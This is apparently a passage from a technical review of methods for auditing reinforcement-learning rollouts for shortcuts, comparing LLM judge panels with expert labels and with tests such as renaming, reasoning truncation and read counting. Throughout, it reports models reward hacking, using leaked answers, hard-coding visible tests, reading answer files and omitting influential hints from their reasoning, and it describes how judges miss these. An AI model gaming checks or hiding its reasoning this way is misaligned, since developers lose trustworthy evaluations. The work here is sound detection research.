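The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions across many subjects. Part of the increase comes from weaker models, which attempted only the harder problems. With only the strongest current version of each model family included, the rates for the two harder sets are still 16.1% and 26.3%.

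The results on easy problems also show that the panel's error rates depend on difficulty. If the panel had wrongly flagged 17% of genuine solutions to easy problems, as it did for hard ones, it would have flagged about 100 of the 603 solutions, but it flagged about 13. The experts labelled only solutions to hard problems, so the share of shortcuts the panel caught on easy problems is unknown.

Ren and colleagues treat all their shortcut rates as lower bounds, because the panel missed 40 confirmed shortcuts and wrongly flagged only 32 genuine solutions. But whether the panel underestimates the rate depends on how common shortcuts are. In a batch of 1,000 solutions with 100 shortcuts, a panel with the same error rates would find 61 of the shortcuts and wrongly flag about 150 genuine solutions, giving a rate of 21% instead of the true 10%. A developer whose tasks allow few shortcuts could easily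 overestimate how often they occur.

The share of credited answers that the panel classed as shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, but the voting rule was not the same for every model. Gemini is on the panel, so flagging one of its answers took the votes of both other judges, while flagging one of GPT-4.1's took two votes out of three. This difference probably explains little of a gap that large, but it could matter for the much smaller gap between Gemini and Kimi K3, which is not on the panel and had a rate of 11.0%.

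In other subjects, judges have been both too lenient and too strict, so an auditor can't assume which way a judge will err. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judges with 48 experts on proofs from university mathematics. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%, and several other judges were also too generous. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a model marking students' proofs was stricter than the teaching assistants. It often found the same mistakes but treated them as more serious.

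### What happens when the judge sees the answer

Ren and colleagues hid the reference answer from their judges. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested what changes when a judge can see it. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam in numbered steps, giving 237 solutions. Of these, 130 had a correct answer and no false step, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer despite a false step. Eight judges had to decide whether each solution contained a false step and, if so, identify the first one.

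A shortcut doesn't have to contain a false step, but the 24 solutions resemble shortcuts in that the final answer doesn't reveal the problem, so a judge has to read the reasoning.

Yeadon and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions that a judge flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes. Random guessing scores 0.5. The judges averaged 0.637 without the answer, 0.712 with an answer labeled in the prompt as unverified, and 0.796 with one labeled as known to be correct.

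A simple program could score higher than that without reading any of the reasoning, so the apparently large improvement may not reflect better checking of reasoning. The program would flag every solution whose answer differed from the reference. It would catch the 83 wrong answers, miss the 24 correct answers with false steps, and flag none of the sound solutions. Its balanced accuracy would be the average of 83/107 and 1, or 0.888.

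Almost all of the gain from showing judges the correct answer came on solutions with wrong answers, where the share they flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with correct answers but false steps, the share flagged fell by 8.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 19.6 to a rise of 3.0. The prompt had warned the judges that a correct answer can follow a false step.

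The result for those 24 solutions is weak evidence on its own. The lead researcher decided 16 of the labels after the physicists and an AI review had disagreed or left them unresolved. The false step undermined the argument for the answer in only two solutions. Eight contained errors that were in exploratory work or that the solver later repaired, seven contained a false side remark, and seven contained an algebraic or numerical error that did not affect the conclusion. Passing some of these may have been reasonable.

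### The swapped-answer experiment

Yeadon and colleagues then tested seven of the judges more directly. They took 82 solutions with wrong answers and left the reasoning unchanged, but presented each solution's wrong answer as the known correct one. If the judges were checking the reasoning, this should have made little difference.

The share of solutions the judges flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower when they saw the matching wrong answer than when they saw the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they saw no answer. In 177 cases, a judge working without the answer had correctly identified the first false step. The same judges passed two of those solutions when they saw the true answer and 98 when they saw the matching wrong answer.

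In the reverse swap, the researchers took 50 sound solutions and gave the judges another model's wrong answer as the correct one. The share of solutions that the judges flagged rose by 58.0 percentage points. In 82.9% of the new flags, the judge blamed a step before the conclusion, although the reference labels showed no false step there.

A judge that does well without the answer can still miss errors when it is given a wrong answer. Fable 5 had the highest balanced accuracy without the answer, at 0.844, but the share of wrong-answer solutions it flagged fell from 83.3% to 19.2% when the supplied answer matched the wrong conclusion.

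Relying on a trustworthy answer is reasonable when the aim is to find wrong solutions. But a rollout audit examines only solutions that have already passed the verifier, so their answers always match the trusted one. Showing the judge that answer adds no information about the method and may make the judge more lenient. The prompt for the search task opens with the statement that the program "passed the tests", which could have the same effect. An auditor can leave that statement out or compare the judge's results with and without it on a labelled sample.

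Hiding the reference answer from the judge also limits the damage when that answer is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found faulty reference answers for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely. Such faults may be more common in synthetic tasks, especially if an unchecked program generated the expected outputs.

A reference solution can also mislead a judge. In the study of teaching assistants, the model sometimes marked students down because their approach differed from the instructor's. A judge of skill use should receive the list of accepted methods instead of a single worked solution, which makes one method look like the only acceptable one.

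### How much the experts disagree

A judge can't be expected to agree with experts more often than experts agree with each other, so an auditor needs both figures. Ren and colleagues' panel agreed with experts 75.4% of the time, but there is no figure for agreement between experts because only one expert labelled each solution, although the experts did recheck their own labels. The panel is close to as good as a person if two experts would agree on 80% of such solutions, but much worse if they would agree on 95%.

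Yeadon and colleagues measured human agreement in a pilot with six annotators and 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the answer was correct and 85.9% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on the first false step. In the main study, the physicists and a separate AI review agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, among solutions that both had labelled. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time.

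This is another reason for the standard to name the tested step. Otherwise, two experts may reach different verdicts by looking at different parts of the solution. Some criteria stay ambiguous even when the standard names the step. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests judges on the actions of computer-using agents, gives the example of an agent that adds a feature to some code and introduces a bug. People could reasonably disagree about whether that is progress.

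Agreement rates also depend on how researchers combine expert labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. The first measure is always more lenient because matching any one expert is enough.

On a question closely related to skill use, a judge can agree with experts about as well as they agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts and a judge decided whether a model had memorised a scientific law. The judge's kappa against the combined expert labels was 0.77, while kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. The contrast with Ren and colleagues' chemistry results suggests that agreement depends heavily on the subject and on how clearly the question is worded.

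A practical minimum is for two experts to label every solution in the sample separately and a third to settle any disagreements. Gonzalez and colleagues did this for their proofs whenever they could. The auditor should keep the original labels, because the settled ones don't show how often the experts disagreed.

### Harder problems need stronger judges

Ren and colleagues found that a judge tends to miss shortcuts on problems it could not solve itself. They also found that a panel with a weaker judge agreed with the experts less than one capable judge did alone. On the solutions used to develop the panel, its kappa against the experts was 0.547. Replacing Claude Opus 4.7 lowered it to 0.464 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.439 with Qwen3.7-Max, while Gemini alone reached 0.529.

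A judge's strength matters even for the simpler job of comparing final answers. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) scored answers to olympiad-level mathematics problems with GPT-5 mini and with Omni-Judge, an older model trained for that purpose. Two mathematicians then examined 100 of the answers on which the judges disagreed. In 14 cases, the question or reference answer was faulty. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest.

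The choice of judge mattered most on the hardest quarter of the problems. Ballon and colleagues tested five models, and the two judges' estimates of one model's accuracy differed by 3.3 percentage points on the easiest quarter and by 12.0 on the hardest. An average over all the problems would understate how unreliable the weaker judge was on the hardest ones.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found a similar link between doing a task and judging it. Judges compared two versions of a response, one of them improved by a model using a user's feedback. They chose the improved version 87.7% of the time on requests where they could make the improvement without feedback, and 72.2% on requests where they could not.

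Giving a judge more time to reason helps with some questions and not others. In *OSWorld-Pro*, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score against human labels rose from 74.8 with no reasoning to 82.0 at the highest setting, while people scored 95.4. (The score combines missed cases and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.) The model's score rose from 67.8 to 94.3 on questions about whether something was complete, but fell from 67.5 to 61.9 on questions about feasibility. An auditor who uses more reasoning should therefore check that it improves the verdict the audit needs.

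As an easy precaution, the auditor can have the judge attempt a sample of the tasks, then report the judge's error rates separately for tasks it solved and tasks it failed. In many training runs the solver is a small model and the judge a much larger one, which gives the judge a large advantage at first. That advantage may shrink as the solver improves and the proposer writes harder tasks.

### Judges and their own work

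Many studies have found that models favour their own answers, but a judge may pass its own mistake only because it cannot see what is wrong. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations using questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong or inferior. They measured how strongly the judge preferred its answer to a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's equally poor answer to the same question. The judges often preferred that answer to the better one too, which accounted, on average, for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in four earlier experiments.

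Most of the judges in that study were older or smaller models choosing between two answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found a stronger effect in some newer models that judged one criterion at a time. In one experiment, judges decided whether a program would pass each hidden test. The true results came from running the tests, so the judges' errors could not be differences of opinion.

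GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when the code came from unrelated models. This ratio exaggerates the practical effect, because GPT-5 misjudged only 3% of all the tests. The ratio stayed between about 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands, which suggests that it was not due only to GPT-5's mistakes being harder to spot. On a test of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two of twelve judges showed a statistically clear preference for their own work. Using a panel of five judges from different model families reduced the preference on that test but did not remove it.

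*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the name attached to a piece of work is enough to bias a judge. Ten models judged sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had chosen a set. Judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's, regardless of who had chosen them. Agent logs often contain the model's name, so an auditor should remove it before passing a rollout to the judge.

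Ren and colleagues found that the models they used as judges were only mildly lenient toward their own solutions. GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3% of its own solutions and 41.9% of those by other models. The other two judges flagged 21.6% of GPT-5.2's solutions, so GPT-5.2's general strictness far outweighed any leniency toward itself.

Excluding each model from judging its own work also lowered the panel's agreement with the experts, from the 77.7% of solutions it would have reached with all three judges voting every time to 75.4%. Using DeepSeek-V3.2 as a substitute would have lowered agreement further, to 72.7%. Ren and colleagues accepted the lower agreement because they wanted to compare models fairly. A developer who audits a single solver can usually avoid this drop by choosing capable judges from other families at the outset. The rule against a model judging its own work also applies to task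 audits, but EvoTD's proposer checked its own programs for the target skill.

### Small changes in wording

A judge may also change its verdict because the auditor reworded the question. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured this with 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge answered two versions of a question twice. The researchers compared its agreement across the two wordings with its agreement across exact repeats, to separate the effect of wording from ordinary randomness.

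Rewording reduced agreement on all four kinds of question tested. The largest drop, about three times the next largest, came when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Agreement fell less on choices such as yes or no, which is one reason to ask judges to name the method a rollout used, or to answer a closed question, rather than rate how fully it used a skill.

Stricter instructions can also reduce a judge's agreement with experts. When Ren and colleagues tightened their rules, GPT-5.2 flagged 73% of the development solutions, and its kappa against the experts was 0.20. They gave that judge an earlier version of the prompt and used the final version for the other two. An auditor who changes the judge should therefore test the prompt again, even if the wording stays the same.

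A judge's verdicts may be consistent yet have little to do with the question. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of each criterion while leaving the conversation and response unchanged. The verdict should have reversed every time, but did so in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. Stronger judges may do much better. The test is easy to adapt to the search task. The auditor can ask whether a program discards a large share of the entries with each comparison, then ask whether it fails to do so. A judge that answers Yes to both is probably reacting to something other than the search. Superficial features of a solution, such as its length or confident phrasing, can also sway judges.

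### When two judges agree

Agreement between judges is easy to measure, but it is not the same as accuracy, and judges can agree with each other much more often than they agree with experts. Ren and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict on 92.5% of a sample of 300 solutions, but no version of the panel agreed with the experts on more than 77.7% of the labelled solutions.

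Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several judges with human labels on essays, conversations and other texts. The judges were Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation, and fast language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with about 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies also made those errors.

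On all seven sets of texts with graded scales, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels. Most of the judges gave lower scores than people did on six of the seven sets, so some of the disagreement may come from a different scoring convention rather than a failure to understand. Either way, agreement between judges can mislead an auditor. If two judges both count a library call as a failure to use binary search, but the standard accepts it, their agreement makes the wrong verdict look more reliable.

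Disagreement between language-model judges can direct experts to solutions that people also find difficult to assess. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) tests models on riddles from many cultures. In the cases where two judges disagreed, people disagreed about whether the answer was right 27% of the time, 8.4 times the rate in the other cases. But the two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, and checking only the cases where they disagreed would miss all of those.

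A stronger model can't reliably settle the disputes either. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a set of judges disagreed with a human grader on 121 of 1,000 proofs. GPT-5.5 regraded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades and agreed with the judges on 45% of them. Some disputes arose because the human grader could give middle scores and the judges could not. Others were about how much a proof may assume, which the written standard should say.

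Experts should label a random sample of the rollouts on which the judges agree, as well as those on which they differ. If the judges all make the same mistake, such as accepting any loop with variables called `low` and `high`, only the expert labels on rollouts where they agree will reveal it.

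## Testing skill use by experiment instead of by reading

Expert labels can show whether a judge reads a solution as an expert would, but not whether the text describes how the solver found its answer, because the expert and the judge read the same text. This matters little when the solution is a program, since the code that ran is the method. It matters much more in mathematics, or when a solver predicts a program's output, because the written reasoning is then the only visible evidence of a method. An auditor can get other evidence by changing something, such as the names in a task or the length of the reasoning, and checking whether the answer still holds.

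### When the reasoning leaves out what mattered

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. One task gives a model a patient's record and asks which of ten thyroid conditions the patient has. The researchers sampled up to 2,000 answers with a particular detail in the record, such as the patient's sex, and up to 2,000 without it. If the model is right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it, the detail made the difference in at least 10 of every 50 correct answers, so the reasoning should cite it in at least 20% of them.

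On records where removing the detail had a clear effect, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers by Qwen3-8B, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model's reasoning almost never used either detail. Errors by the judge that read the reasoning do not seem to explain this, since its labels matched the researchers' labels 93% to 95% of the time.

Bürger and colleagues ruled out a common explanation for such omissions, which is that the model could already give the answer and wrote the reasoning afterwards to justify it. They counted only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning. They also took reasoning written without the patient's sex, stopped it at the point where the answer was settled, added the sex to the record and asked for the answer again. Adding the sex at that point produced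 only about 7% of the full effect, so most of its influence had worked through the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention it.

Reading the reasoning may work better for a skill audit than these results suggest. A patient's sex can slightly influence many steps without needing a step of its own, whereas repeatedly halving a list takes several steps. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become a reliable guide when what is being detected requires enough consecutive steps, but they have not tested this. Their method compares rates, so it can't identify which individual answers a detail influenced.

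What an auditor can detect also depends on which text they keep. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The model mentioned the hint only in its thinking text in 55.4% of these cases, and did not mention it at all in 11.8%. An auditor who kept only the final solutions would have found no mention of the hint in either group. The percentages are approximate because Young searched for keywords, and words such as "pattern" and "evaluation" can appear for other reasons.

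Reinforcement learning does not reliably make a model's reasoning matter more to its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning at each token and measured how far the probability of its final answer differed from that with the full reasoning. The average difference is the reasoning's causal importance, and zero means the reasoning changed nothing. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of puzzle. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18.

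On puzzles where the model's reasoning ended up unimportant to the answer and too vague for another model to follow, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well or better. A judge reading those rollouts would classify text that had little to do with the answer.

### Change the names and check the same answer again

Helff and colleagues used the renaming check to train a model, but it also works as an audit, which they call isomorphic perturbation testing. The solver answers once, and the auditor checks that answer on the original task and on a copy in which every train and car has a new name but the same colour, length and other attributes. A general rule passes both checks. An answer that passes only the first, such as a list of eastbound trains, counts as a shortcut. The auditor needs no access to the model or its reasoning.

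Helff and colleagues gave each model 250 tasks at each of four levels of difficulty. These are the numbers of shortcuts:

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

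The other models produced none. They included every model that, as far as Helff and colleagues could tell, had not been trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but also two OLMo-3 models that had.

On the hard tasks, GPT-5 nano found a real rule only 3% of the time, while GPT-5 found one 50% of the time. The lax verifier would pass shortcuts as well as real rules, which gives GPT-5 nano a pass rate of about 77% and GPT-5 about 50%. GPT-5 nano, the weakest of the GPT-5 models, would therefore look like the strongest, even though about 96% of its passes were shortcuts.

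A judge might also miss some of the shortcuts. GPT-5 wrote one answer in the form of a general rule, with a variable for the train, but the conditions listed individual cars by name. This answer fails after renaming, just as the plain list does.

The test finds only shortcuts that depend on the names, though. A solver could list a full description of every eastbound train, such as "a red car and two short blue ones, or a long green one". That answer would still pass after the renaming, even though it states no general pattern. The test also needs an answer that can be run on the altered task, such as a rule or a program, so it does not work directly on a final number. Helff and colleagues tried it only on train puzzles.

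In the search task, an auditor can get the same effect by replacing every number x with 3x + 7. The list 3, 8, 12, 19, 27, 31, 40, 56 becomes 16, 31, 43, 64, 88, 100, 127, 175, and a query for 31 becomes a query for 100. The order has not changed, so the correct position is still 5. A program that looks up stored answers fails on the new list. A linear scan passes because it is a general method, though not the intended one. The renaming test can therefore expose memorised answers but can't show whether a program used a scan or a binary search.

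### Cut the reasoning short

If a solver copied a leaked answer, it could have given that answer long before the end of its reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on this idea, called TRACE. The test cuts a response's reasoning at several points, forces the model to answer immediately at each one, and records the average reward. In mathematics, it samples five answers per cut. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept, and a high score means that the answer was available early.

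Here is an invented example with five cuts:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver copied a leaked answer | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Solver worked the answer out | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 |

Wang and colleagues flag a response if its score is above the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

To test the method, they trained models on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one, the correct answer to a mathematics problem appeared in the prompt disguised as the problem's ID number. To find out which responses relied on the ID, they replaced it with a wrong answer and checked whether the model then failed. An auditor who already suspects a particular leak can use this test on its own.

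On a mix of problems with and without the leak, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0. (F1 combines the share of cheating that a test finds with the share of its flags that are right, and 1 is perfect.) A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that read the reasoning reached about 0.7. On programming tasks with a leaked solution, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a smaller Qwen2.5 reader scored below 0.1. Current judges are much stronger than those readers, but a stronger judge may not help when the response contains no sign of the leak.

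TRACE can also help find a leak that nobody suspected. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model identified the leaked ID numbers, but it did not when the groups were based on a reader's verdicts.

The test has several blind spots:

- A model may solve an easy problem early and keep writing, which raises its score although it did nothing wrong.
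- If a solver can guess the answer, as in a multiple-choice question, its reasoning may contribute little whether or not it cheated.
- If the model already exploited leaks before training, the threshold will be too high.
- TRACE can't score a response without reasoning, and one small model in the study learned to stop writing any.
- Wang and colleagues expect that training a model to lower its score would teach it to hide the answer until the end, although they did not test this.

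TRACE can also mislead a skill audit because it measures when the answer became available, not which method produced it. In the earlier task of finding every two-digit number equal to twice the product of its digits, Ben tested the numbers in order and stopped at 36, so his answer became available only at the end and his score would be close to 0. Ana tested all 90 numbers and passed 36 about 30% of the way through. She would have given the right answer if cut off at any later point, so her score would be about 0.7. If the target skill is exhaustive enumeration, TRACE would flag Ana, who used it, and pass Ben, who took a shortcut.

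Later versions have the same problem because they still depend on timing. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) needs no verifier because it measures how early a model commits to its own final answer. It treats early commitment as a reason for suspicion, not proof. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) reports an F1 score 4.3% better than existing methods on mathematics and code. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) adds that no standard exists for checking such measures when nobody knows how the model reasoned. An auditor can still use a high TRACE score to choose rollouts for an expert to review, especially if other correct rollouts on the same task score much lower.

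### Make the input larger

Brute force usually slows down faster than the intended method as the input grows. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) give a model the code of a function on strings of digits and an output, and ask for inputs that produce that output. The model can work backwards through the function, which they call derivation, or try whole strings until some fit, which they call enumeration. Lengthening the strings from four digits to ten raises the number of possible strings from 10,000 to 10 billion.

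Pang and Wang trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on tasks that had outputs of four to six digits and required two solutions. On unfamiliar functions of the same size, the model was right about 90% of the time and, according to a judge, used derivation in 85% of its responses. They then made the tasks harder in four ways. When the tasks required more solutions, accuracy stayed above 80%. In the other three tests, which used longer outputs or functions that change a string's length, the model used derivation in less than 50% of its responses. Accuracy dropped to 6% on the functions that change the length. In most failures, the model kept trying digits until it ran out of space.

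Most of the original solutions were derivations, and the model switched methods when the tasks became harder, so an auditor would be wrong to take the collapse as proof that it had used brute force all along. Giving the solver a larger task tests whether its skill carries over, not how it solved the smaller one.

If the solution is code, the auditor can run the saved program again on a larger input, knowing that its method hasn't changed. If there are always as many queries as entries, going from 10,000 entries to 100,000 makes a scan take about 100 times as long and a binary search about 12 times as long. Measuring this growth is more informative than checking a single time limit, because whether a program meets the limit also depends on the language and the machine. But the auditor still can't use it to tell binary search from a lookup table, which has a similar growth of about 10 times.

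### Build the task so that the method shows

Pang and Wang designed their task so that a reader could easily tell the two strategies apart, but they still needed a judge to do the reading. For some skills, the verifier can record the method directly. In the search task, for example, it could pass the program a list that looks ordinary but counts each time the program reads an entry.

With 1,000 entries, a binary search needs about 10 reads per query, or 20 if it reads each middle entry twice. A scan needs up to 1,000 reads, jumping ahead in blocks of 32 needs up to about 63, and building a lookup table requires reading all 1,000 entries first. A limit of 30 reads therefore rejects all three alternatives if the tests include queries near their worst cases. A program with stored answers may read almost nothing, which is just as easy to detect. Counting reads doesn't reveal whether the solver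 wrote the search, because `bisect_left` reads about the same entries as a hand-written loop.

This is harder in mathematics, but a task can sometimes ask for a formula instead of a number. If a solver has to give the roots of x² + bx + c in terms of b and c, the verifier can test the formula on hidden values of b and c, so the solver can't succeed by trying numbers until some fit. The solver could still recall the formula from memory, which may or may not count as using the skill under the written standard.

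### Run new tests before a judge approves them

A developer who finds a weak task will often ask a model to write stronger tests and a judge to check them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) showed that this can go badly. The audit used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects. On 14 of 49 tasks, a model wrote an incorrect fix that passed the project's tests.

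Rajan then tried to repair 11 weak tasks. A model wrote new tests, each meant to reject a known bad fix, and a judge read each test and voted three times on whether it would work. According to the judge, 10 of the 11 tasks were now sound. Rajan ran eight of the approved tests, each paired with its bad fix, and only one pair worked. Six of the other tests failed on the known-good solution, so they would have rejected correct work, and the seventh could not run in its test file. One faulty test required the function `escape` to turn HTML codes back into characters, when it does the opposite. The judge had correctly identified what each test was meant to check but missed the errors in the tests themselves.

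In the next run, every new test had to pass on the known-good solution before it went to the judge. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed. The judge did not assess those 65, so the direct evidence that it misses faulty tests comes from the smaller, earlier sample, in which it approved all six faulty tests. When the model could try again after a failure, the procedure repaired 9 of the 11 tasks. Rajan estimates that it would have repaired only 3 without retries.

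Even the nine depend partly on the judge, which still decided whether each test would reject the bad fix. Running the test on the bad fix would check this directly. Likewise, a skill auditor should run any test meant to defeat scanning on a known binary search and a known scan, and add it only if the binary search passes and the scan fails.

The sample is small, and the model that wrote the tests, Claude Sonnet 4, is now old. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but running the tests takes so few resources that there is no good reason to skip it.

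### Fixed checks against judges

Some researchers conclude that a judge should be a last resort. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 1,490 tasks from professional work, such as programs for machine tools and financial workbooks. If the only proposed way to score a task is to ask a model whether the result looks correct, reviewers reject the task until someone finds a feature that code can check. The most common scoring method first checks a condition such as "no collisions in the tool's path", gives zero to results that fail, and scores the rest for quality. A minority of tasks, such as those that produce video clips, use a judge to answer narrow yes-or-no questions about specific evidence.

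Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reaches a similar position after months of running systems that rewrite their own prompts to earn a better score from a judge. In one case, a judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that contained passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. Four attempts at rewriting the judge's instructions failed to raise its agreement with reference scores. Asking for reasons before the score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, although a model had supplied most of the reference scores. Wahi's rule is that a fixed check's rejection always stands, even if the judge approves.

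Yet Wahi regards judges as the only option that works at scale for questions of meaning, and lists three kinds of judge failure that no fixed check can remedy. Fixed checks also make mistakes. One of Wahi's compared the passage an agent quoted with a reference passage and required half the words to match. It failed agents that had quoted the right sentence but left out the standard wording around it. Rajan's 65 faulty tests were also fixed checks, and each would have given the same wrong result every time.

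The case for judges is stronger in a skill audit, which examines how an agent produced its output, than in *Agents' Last Exam*, where Sun and colleagues score the output itself. No program can reliably decide whether a proof relies on divisibility or whether an unfamiliar algorithm belongs among the accepted methods. A strict ban on judges would limit auditors to skills with easily measured effects, such as a change in running time.

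Developers who generate their own tasks can redesign a task until code can check more of it, as Sun and colleagues do, but they often don't. Using a judge to tell a scan from a binary search seems hard to justify when a read counter could do the same. For a collection of existing mathematics problems, there may be no alternative to a judge.

### Which test to pair with the judge

For code, the auditor should run the saved program on altered values and larger inputs, and count its reads where the task allows. The judge can then assess what remains, such as whether the solver wrote its own search and whether an unfamiliar method counts. The judge should read the program itself. In an example from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model passed the visible tests with a table of stored answers that appeared in its code but not in its reasoning.

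Hidden tests don't catch every shortcut. *HACKTRACE* (2026) found 150 rollouts that contained a shortcut but passed hidden tests. Nearly all of them took a routine that also solved the hidden inputs and added special cases for the visible ones. Such a program may still contain a real binary search, so the auditor should again check which lines ran.

Showing the judge several rollouts of the same task together may also help. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), whose benchmark is also called TRACE, GPT-5.2 detected 63% of cheating rollouts when it could compare them with others and 45% when it read them one at a time.

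For mathematics, the truncation test is probably the best one to pair with a judge, if the auditor can make the solver continue from partial reasoning. With ten cuts and five answers at each, it adds 50 short answers per rollout, so it may be practical only for a sample. If the judge accepts a derivation but the solver could give the answer at the start, an expert should look for a leak or a remembered answer. If the judge reports a long brute-force search and the truncation test finds nothing unusual, the judge's verdict should stand, because the test can't detect brute force. The auditor can also change the numbers in the problem and rerun the solver. Repeated failures suggest that the solver memorised the original answer or guessed it, but they don't prove it.

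Paired rollouts with and without a skill file show whether the file helps an agent, but the auditor can learn more about how the agent uses the file by changing one rule in it. Suppose the file sets a limit of 100 requests per minute. The auditor changes it to 70 and runs the agent several times with each version. If the limit in the agent's output changes with the file, the agent is using that rule. If it stays at 100, the number is coming from somewhere else. For rules that leave no such trace in the output, such as an instruction to inspect the data before choosing a method, the judge can read the tool record.

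An agent can also find answers in its workspace. An easy way to detect this is to include a task that no agent can pass without seeing the expected answer. Wahi discovered this by accident, when a set of 47 contract tasks included a faulty one that required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Agents passed all 47 because they had found files with the expected answers. In a clean workspace without those files, the pass rate was 68.1%.

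## Turning verdicts into a rate with an error margin

The share of rollouts that a judge flags can differ from the share that took a shortcut, because the judge flags some genuine solutions by mistake and misses some shortcuts. With expert labels for some of the rollouts, an auditor can correct for both errors and calculate a margin of error for the corrected rate.

### The standard correction

Flags come from two places. The judge flags some of the real shortcuts, in proportion to its sensitivity, and some of the genuine solutions, in proportion to 1 − specificity. So:

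flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

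The panel of judges that Ren and colleagues tested had a sensitivity of 61.2% and a specificity of 83.2%. It flagged 32.4% of the labelled solutions, while the experts found shortcuts in 35.2%. These rates are close only because the panel's 32 false alarms, a third of its flags, nearly offset its 40 misses.

According to Lee and colleagues, the two errors cancel when the true rate is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is about 30% for this panel. The raw figure is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above. If only 5% of solutions were shortcuts, just 16% of the panel's flags would be right, so a developer who deleted all flagged rollouts would mostly be deleting solutions that weren't shortcuts.

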